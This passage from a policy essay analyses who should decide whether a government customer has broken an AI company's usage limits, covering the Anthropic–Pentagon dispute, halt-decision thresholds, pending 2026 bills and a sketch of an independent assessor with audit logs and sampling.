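where q is the probability that the customer is breaking the rule, H the harm of letting the violation continue, W the cost of a wrongful halt and R the retaliation the seller expects. The seller should therefore halt only if q is greater than (W + R) / (H + W).

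Suppose the harm from a violation, H, is 10 and the harm from a wrongful halt, W, is 40, because a wrongful halt could leave soldiers without a tool they depend on. With no retaliation, the seller should halt if it is more than 80 per cent sure of a violation. If it expects retaliation of 5, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. At 10 it reaches 100 per cent, and the seller would not halt even if it were certain. A powerful customer can protect a violation by ensuring that retaliation would hurt the seller at least as much as the violation hurts its victims. Less retaliation is needed if the seller gives strangers' losses less weight than its own. If it counts H as 5, retaliation of 5 is enough to keep it from halting.

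In the classifier example, a single alert puts q at about 0.02. To raise it to 0.8, the seller needs further evidence that is about 210 times as likely when the customer is breaking the rule as when it is not. A leaked document might be that strong, but a vague reply from a contractor is not.

Blocking one request is easier to justify. If H is 1 and W is 0.01, the threshold without retaliation is just under 1 per cent, so one alert is enough. A provider may therefore be justified in refusing a flagged request even when the same evidence doesn't justify suspending the account. But W is not small for some requests, such as one that helps to aim an interceptor at an incoming missile.

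The D.C. Circuit's ruling raises R for sellers that can enforce their limits. In her dissent, quoted by CCIA, Judge Henderson objected that the majority treats a contractor as a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She wrote that Anthropic's replacement must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that, even before the ruling, trade associations of government contractors feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process".

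In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, the commentator thezvi reports that Altman claims to be ready to "pull the plug" if the Pentagon goes too far, and argues that the contract terms hardly matter because the deal rests on trust between the two sides. Altman can cut off the service, but doing so would hurt OpenAI more now than when he made the promise.

Retaliation has limits when the government wants the product. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports cited in the district court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Judge Lin's preliminary injunction was already in force, so we can't tell what the government would have done without a court order. But these events suggest that a seller with a better model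 than its rivals risks less by refusing.

Rivals can also make refusal costly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, model research institutions that each choose a level of restraint r between 0 and 1. An institution's payoff is

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

where r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors, β the advantage of taking military work, γ the reputational benefit of restraint and κ its cost. The first term grows as competitors become more restrained, because an institution with few scruples can take the work they turn down. If every institution makes its best choice and all end up at the same level, that level is γ / (β + 2κ). With the paper's default values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, it is 0.15.

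Those values are assumptions, but the mechanism resembles what happened when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's exclusion. The paper's remedy is a protected veto that holds everyone to a set level of restraint. Its model assumes the veto works perfectly, so it cannot show whether a real veto would work.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that militaries build systems that let them replace one supplier's model with another's, or keep operating with reduced capability without it. This would make a wrongful halt less damaging. If W falls from 40 to 10 and there is no retaliation, the seller's threshold drops from 80 to 50 per cent. But a customer that can switch models easily can also take the prohibited use to another supplier, so a halt prevents less harm. If it prevents only 2 units of harm instead of 10, the threshold rises to 83 per cent.

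### Should the government or the company judge?

A seller could apply such a rule correctly and still have no right to decide. The state's claim to decide rests mainly on its electoral mandate. Under Secretary Michael told reporters in February 2026 that it was "not democratic" for a company to set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). In a Washington Times opinion piece, Leamer (2026) adds that companies supplying radar, jet engines and even food service had no veto over military use.

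The state also knows more about each operation. Officials can see whose phone a number belongs to, what an informant said and what might happen if they wait. A company that judges from a leaked document may get the facts badly wrong. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* gives another reason for state control. A commander might personally approve every action but choose only among the options that a supplier's model would produce, so human approval does not guarantee that the state controls the decision.

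The electoral mandate is weaker for some rules than for others. Michael said that surveillance laws had "been run through the democratic process", but on autonomous weapons he pointed to regulations that the Pentagon had issued. The Pentagon can rewrite those without a vote in Congress. Voters also cannot punish officials for programmes that are kept secret from them.

The government has a conflict of interest, because the officials who want the intelligence work for the same department as the lawyers who decide whether collecting it is allowed. Courts are only a partial check. The D.C. Circuit majority called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security assessments, and the secrecy that gives the state its better information also keeps outsiders from finding its mistakes.

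The company's best claim is that it knows its product. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but if the buyer's tests are that limited, the maker's warnings about how a model fails deserve more weight. The company's knowledge is relevant to whether Claude can reliably choose a target, but much less relevant to how closely a government may watch its citizens.

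For that question, the company has to rely on its freedom not to take part. It needs no special expertise to decline work it considers wrong, even if the work is lawful. This freedom justifies refusing to sell, or selling with limits the customer knows about and accepts, but it does not let the company decide what the government does with other tools.

Companies have conflicts of interest too. A seller loses revenue if it finds that a large customer broke the rules, so it may prefer not to look. It can also profit from a public refusal. Chatham House noted that downloads of Claude rose after Anthropic's stand. A company can also change its position, and the people who relied on the earlier one have no say. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018 after its staff revolted, but it now supplies AI for classified work.

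Sahoo and colleagues propose that communities exposed to surveillance or automated targeting get binding votes in the bodies that hold a veto. They also want defined grounds for using the veto, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. This would bring in people with a direct stake in the outcome, but they would face the same secrecy as the company, and probably more.

On the evidence of these cases, the company is the better judge of whether its product is reliable enough for a task, and the state is the better judge of the facts of a particular operation. Neither is a good judge of whether the state has stayed within the limits on its surveillance, because the state would be judging itself and the company cannot see enough of what the state does.

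Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Congress should write the rules. Even if it did, someone would still have to decide whether the analyst's search broke them, so some proposals would assign such decisions to independent assessors.

### Where the comparisons fail

In arms transfers and export controls, a state judges a buyer, often a foreign one, whereas in the AI contracts a company judges its own government. When Congress cut off arms to Turkey in 1975, its members answered to American voters for how others used American weapons, and Turkish voters had no claim to decide what the United States would supply. Anthropic has no voters, and the Pentagon answers to the public that Anthropic says it wants to protect. A company therefore cannot draw authority to judge from the long history of conditions on arms sales.

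That history does weaken the argument that no military can work with a supplier's restrictions. Many foreign armies accept limits on how they use American weapons and to whom they transfer them, and they let American officials inspect their depots. They accept these terms from an ally that could stop supplying them in wartime. The Pentagon may still have good reasons to refuse similar terms from a company.

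The cases also differ in how the buyer could retaliate. Turkey could take over American bases on its territory, but it could not regulate the US government or order it to keep delivering. Washington threatened Anthropic with both compulsion and exclusion in a single meeting. Microsoft and Cellebrite cut off agencies of foreign states, which had less power over the companies than their home governments do, so these decisions are weak evidence of whether either company would cut off an agency at home.

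The best-known comparison is with a fighter aircraft. Rozenshtein, quoted in Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026), wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it "which missions it could fly", though he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic's court challenge, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. His comparison fits the ban on mass surveillance fairly well, because that ban excludes a kind of mission. It fits the ban on autonomous weapons less well, because Anthropic described that limit as a statement of what Claude could safely do, much as an aircraft maker tells pilots how fast they may fly and how much they may carry. Leamer's list has a different weakness. It includes GPS, which the US government owns and operates, so no supplier could veto its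 use.

Sahoo and colleagues offer nuclear inspections as a precedent for a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has strong rights to inspect, but its inspectors can only report a violation and cannot order a state to stop. They also have uranium and plutonium to measure, whereas a forbidden search on a classified network leaves nothing an outsider could measure. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty places its inspection duties on states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, keep their arsenals out of the inspectors' reach. An AI company that wants to check on the Pentagon is therefore trying to inspect a state that the treaty exempts from those duties.

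## Proposals to give the judgment to a third party

If an intelligence office and its AI supplier disagree about whether a search broke a surveillance limit, someone outside both could decide. But no outsider could rule on every use, because some happen too fast. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief described one such case from the Iran war in a June court filing. He said a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to work in Palantir's targeting software that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. A third party could realistically approve a type of use beforehand or look for patterns afterwards.

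### Courts and contract appeals boards

Courts and boards of contract appeals, which are tribunals of specialist judges, already judge these disputes by default. A seller with an ordinary federal contract first files a claim with the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. If the claim is for more than $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide it or set a date for doing so. The seller then has 90 days to appeal to a board or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Boards have a faster track for small claims, with a target of 180 days, but a contested appeal over a larger sum often takes two years or more.

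The seller usually has to keep working while a dispute is pending, and Tillipman notes that the remedy is usually money. A board cannot issue an injunction to stop a use. But its ruling binds both parties, so the seller might get an authoritative interpretation of the limit for the next dispute.

Constitutional cases can move faster. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction within weeks of suing, but it waited more than five months for Judge Lin's final ruling and 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Both courts judged how the government had treated a supplier and did not have to decide whether a particular military use of Claude broke a limit.

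Secret evidence would make that decision much harder. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge may have to dismiss a claim or a defence that depends on it. This happened in a contract dispute over the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Navy cancelled in 1991. The Navy said the manufacturers had defaulted, and they answered that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing secrets, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood on the day they sued. They settled in 2014. If a court did the same in a dispute over surveillance, the agency could continue the surveillance.

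Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court routinely handle secrets. They approve certain kinds of surveillance in closed proceedings, usually after hearing only from the government. But the court has no authority over contract disputes, and agencies have bought location data without seeking its approval.

### Boards that rule while the work goes on

Many contracts for large construction projects set up a standing dispute board, because work cannot stop for two years while a court decides who pays for a delay. Under the 2017 standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, the parties appoint one or three experts at the start. The experts visit the site regularly and know the project before any dispute begins. They have 84 days to decide a dispute, and both parties must comply with the decision at once. A party that objects within 28 days can go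 to arbitration, but it must comply until an arbitrator overturns the decision.

A similar board could work for the Pentagon's "other transactions", because the parties to those agreements write their own dispute rules. Its members would need security clearances to read the agency's orders and records. The board would change which side is harmed by delay, because its reading of a limit would prevail after a few weeks. At present the Pentagon's reading generally prevails until a court rules.

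A builder can repay money that a board wrongly awarded, but the comparison is weaker for uses that nobody can undo, such as identifying people at a protest. A dispute board would therefore be more useful against a continuing programme than against a single search. The debate over military AI rarely mentions dispute boards.

### Inspectors general and congressional committees

The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with security clearances and a broad legal right to the department's records, but he works inside the department. The defence secretary can stop him from investigating matters such as operational plans and intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress. The president can remove him, as Trump removed the previous inspector general in January 2025. His findings are not binding, and his investigations often last many months. He can also decline a case, as he did when nine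 senators asked him to examine the Starlink slowdown in Ukraine.

Congressional committees can hold secret hearings, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but both depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Congress has already used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, to require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days if it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must also explain why and for how long. It apparently does not have to notify them again if the waiver lasts longer than planned.

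Congress also ordered the Pentagon to assess the major AI systems it uses, but the assessments are not due until January 2028. They cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful tool in a forty-person intelligence office could be excluded.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy group, wants Congress to check AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract, according to Axios. It also wants a "five-second rule", which would guarantee the operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think before approving an attack. Congressional committees could perhaps carry out the check with enough technical staff, but they could not enforce the five-second rule without records from the weapons.

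### The 2026 bills

Several bills would create such records or ban particular uses.

| Proposal | Main limits | Who would apply them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Senator Slotkin) | No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, no AI monitoring of people in the United States, no autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment | The Pentagon; the secretary could waive the last ban in extraordinary circumstances |
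| HALO Act (Senator Schiff) | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | The Pentagon, which would keep records of how it chose targets |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Senator Gillibrand) | Written approval before "high-consequence" uses | A senior Pentagon official, with notice to Congress |
| Senate defence bill | The same three kinds of ban as Slotkin's, without her waiver | The Pentagon, through reviews, tests and a store of incident reports |
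| House defence bill | An updated policy on autonomous weapons and AI that influences the use of force | The Pentagon, with a programme for reporting AI incidents |

Slotkin's bill is the narrowest, and her office argues in *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that some command decisions are too consequential for machines. Gizmodo reports that Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers. This protection might matter as much as the record-keeping, since leaks led to the discovery of Unit 8200's archive. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes another bill, introduced in July, that would make the Pentagon's existing policy on human judgment law.

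Gillibrand's bill comes closest to defining "mass surveillance". The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to map a person's habits, movements, associations or routines. An assessor could apply that definition to a search of purchased location records without first deciding whether the search was "mass" surveillance. The bill also requires logs good enough for a later investigation. Congress would normally be notified of a new category of use 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But the approving official could be an under secretary, the rank Emil Michael held when he wrote the case against Anthropic.

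The Senate defence bill would require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill's surveillance provisions are also less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

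These bills leave most of the judging to the Pentagon, but they could still change what the AI contracts allow. If Congress banned a use, "any lawful use" would no longer include it, and Google and xAI would not have to renegotiate. A company that objected to the use could argue that it was illegal instead of relying on its own policy.

By mid-November, none of these proposals had become law. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (KLVI, *House Passes $1.1 Trillion Defense Policy Bill*, 2026). The Senate committee approved its version 18 to 9 in June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). Democrats then blocked it on the Senate floor over the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove a provision on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes,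 *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). Leaders of both chambers usually negotiate a compromise that passes in December or January, and they could drop or weaken the AI provisions in that compromise.

A separate bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The Pentagon would learn more about the companies, which would gain no new information about it.

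### Assessors inside the AI companies

AI companies have recently given outsiders much closer access to their work. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

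These assessors examine the companies, not their customers. METR's staff can study how Anthropic trains and monitors Claude, but their agreement with Anthropic gives them no right to enter a classified network and read the Pentagon's requests to Claude. The assessors also cannot order either company to do anything.

Banking offers a better precedent for checking a government. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began searching records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, for signs of terrorist financing. Under a 2010 agreement between the United States and the European Union, independent overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can watch these searches as they happen and block any that lack a proper link to terrorism. The Treasury probably accepted outside overseers because it needed data that Europe could withhold. The overseers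 also apply a fairly narrow test, whereas an AI assessor would have to judge many kinds of task.

### One possible design

The following proposal is illustrative, and its time limits are invented. It is meant to let a third party who can see how the technology is used judge whether that use is prohibited, without revealing the use to the seller.

1. The agency and the seller write down the limits, with examples, and jointly appoint an assessor whose staff have clearances. Neither side can dismiss the assessor during a fixed term.
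2. The agency keeps the logs on its own network, in a form that it cannot alter unnoticed. They record each request and answer, the office that made the request, and its stated purpose and legal authority.
3. The assessor reads a random sample of sessions and those that an automated monitor rates as risky. It can ask the agency for a warrant, an order or the source of the data.
4. If the assessor suspects a breach, the agency has ten days to explain or correct it.
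5. The assessor then tells the seller only whether the agency crossed a limit, and which one.
6. The seller can suspend the service for the office concerned after seven days' notice.
7. If an operation under way depends on the service, its commander can postpone the suspension for up to 30 days by certifying this in writing to the assessor and to the congressional defence committees.

If an office used OpenAI's model to search purchased location records for people who attended a protest, the assessor could see where the records came from and whether the office was looking for particular Americans. OpenAI would learn that the office had crossed the surveillance limit, but not which base or protest was involved. The assessor's finding would be much stronger evidence than a contractor's remark, and it could justify suspending that office, which a single classifier alert could not.

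A form of the monitor in step 3 already assigns risk scores to prompts in Claude Gov, though Anthropic cannot read them. Step 6 would be harder with Claude Gov because Anthropic cannot switch the model off, so the agency or the contractor running the platform would have to promise to block the office's access.

Random sampling would catch repeated breaches more reliably than isolated ones. If 1 per cent of an office's sessions broke a limit and the assessor read 200 of them at random, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of seeing a breach. If the office made one forbidden search in 50,000 sessions, a sample of the same size would have a 0.4 per cent chance of including it. To find rare breaches, the assessor would depend on whistleblowers and on the monitor, which raises many false alarms.

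### Objections to the design

The government could capture the assessor. It grants and can revoke security clearances, and staff who hope for other classified work may avoid offending it. The seller could also exert pressure if it paid the assessor. A fixed term and joint funding would help, but staff who spend years inside an agency may still adopt its view of its problems.

The procedure is also slow compared with the use under review. A search takes minutes, while the sketch allows at least 17 days between a suspected breach and a suspension, and at least 47 if a commander postpones it. According to figures from the monitoring group Airwars that Just Security cites, US and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days. A 30-day postponement could have covered most of that campaign. Without the power to postpone, though, troops might lose a tool during a battle because of a breach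 by someone else in the same office.

Even a yes-or-no answer can disclose a secret. If the assessor told a seller that the Pentagon had crossed the limit on autonomous weapons, the seller would learn that the Pentagon was probably using such weapons. To reveal less, the assessor could report only every three months, without dates, but the seller would then wait longer to learn of a violation. The logs would also be valuable to a foreign spy, because they would show what the agency wanted to know. Much of this risk exists wherever an agency keeps such records, but every extra person with access adds to it.

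An assessor could also enforce only the limits the parties had written into their contract. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Even a scrupulous assessor of those contracts would therefore do little for people in allied countries. Rosen argues that contracts cannot replace a proper framework of public rules.

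The hardest objection to overcome is that the government can refuse the terms. The design answers one of the Pentagon's complaints, because no company employee would judge an operation or be on call to approve exceptions. But Hegseth told officials in his memo to avoid limits beyond the law, and an assessor would make such limits easier to enforce. The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that insists on them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was close to replacing Anthropic, about seven months after Trump's ban. Congress could prevent this by requiring an assessor in every military AI contract, so that no supplier could win business by offering to do without one.
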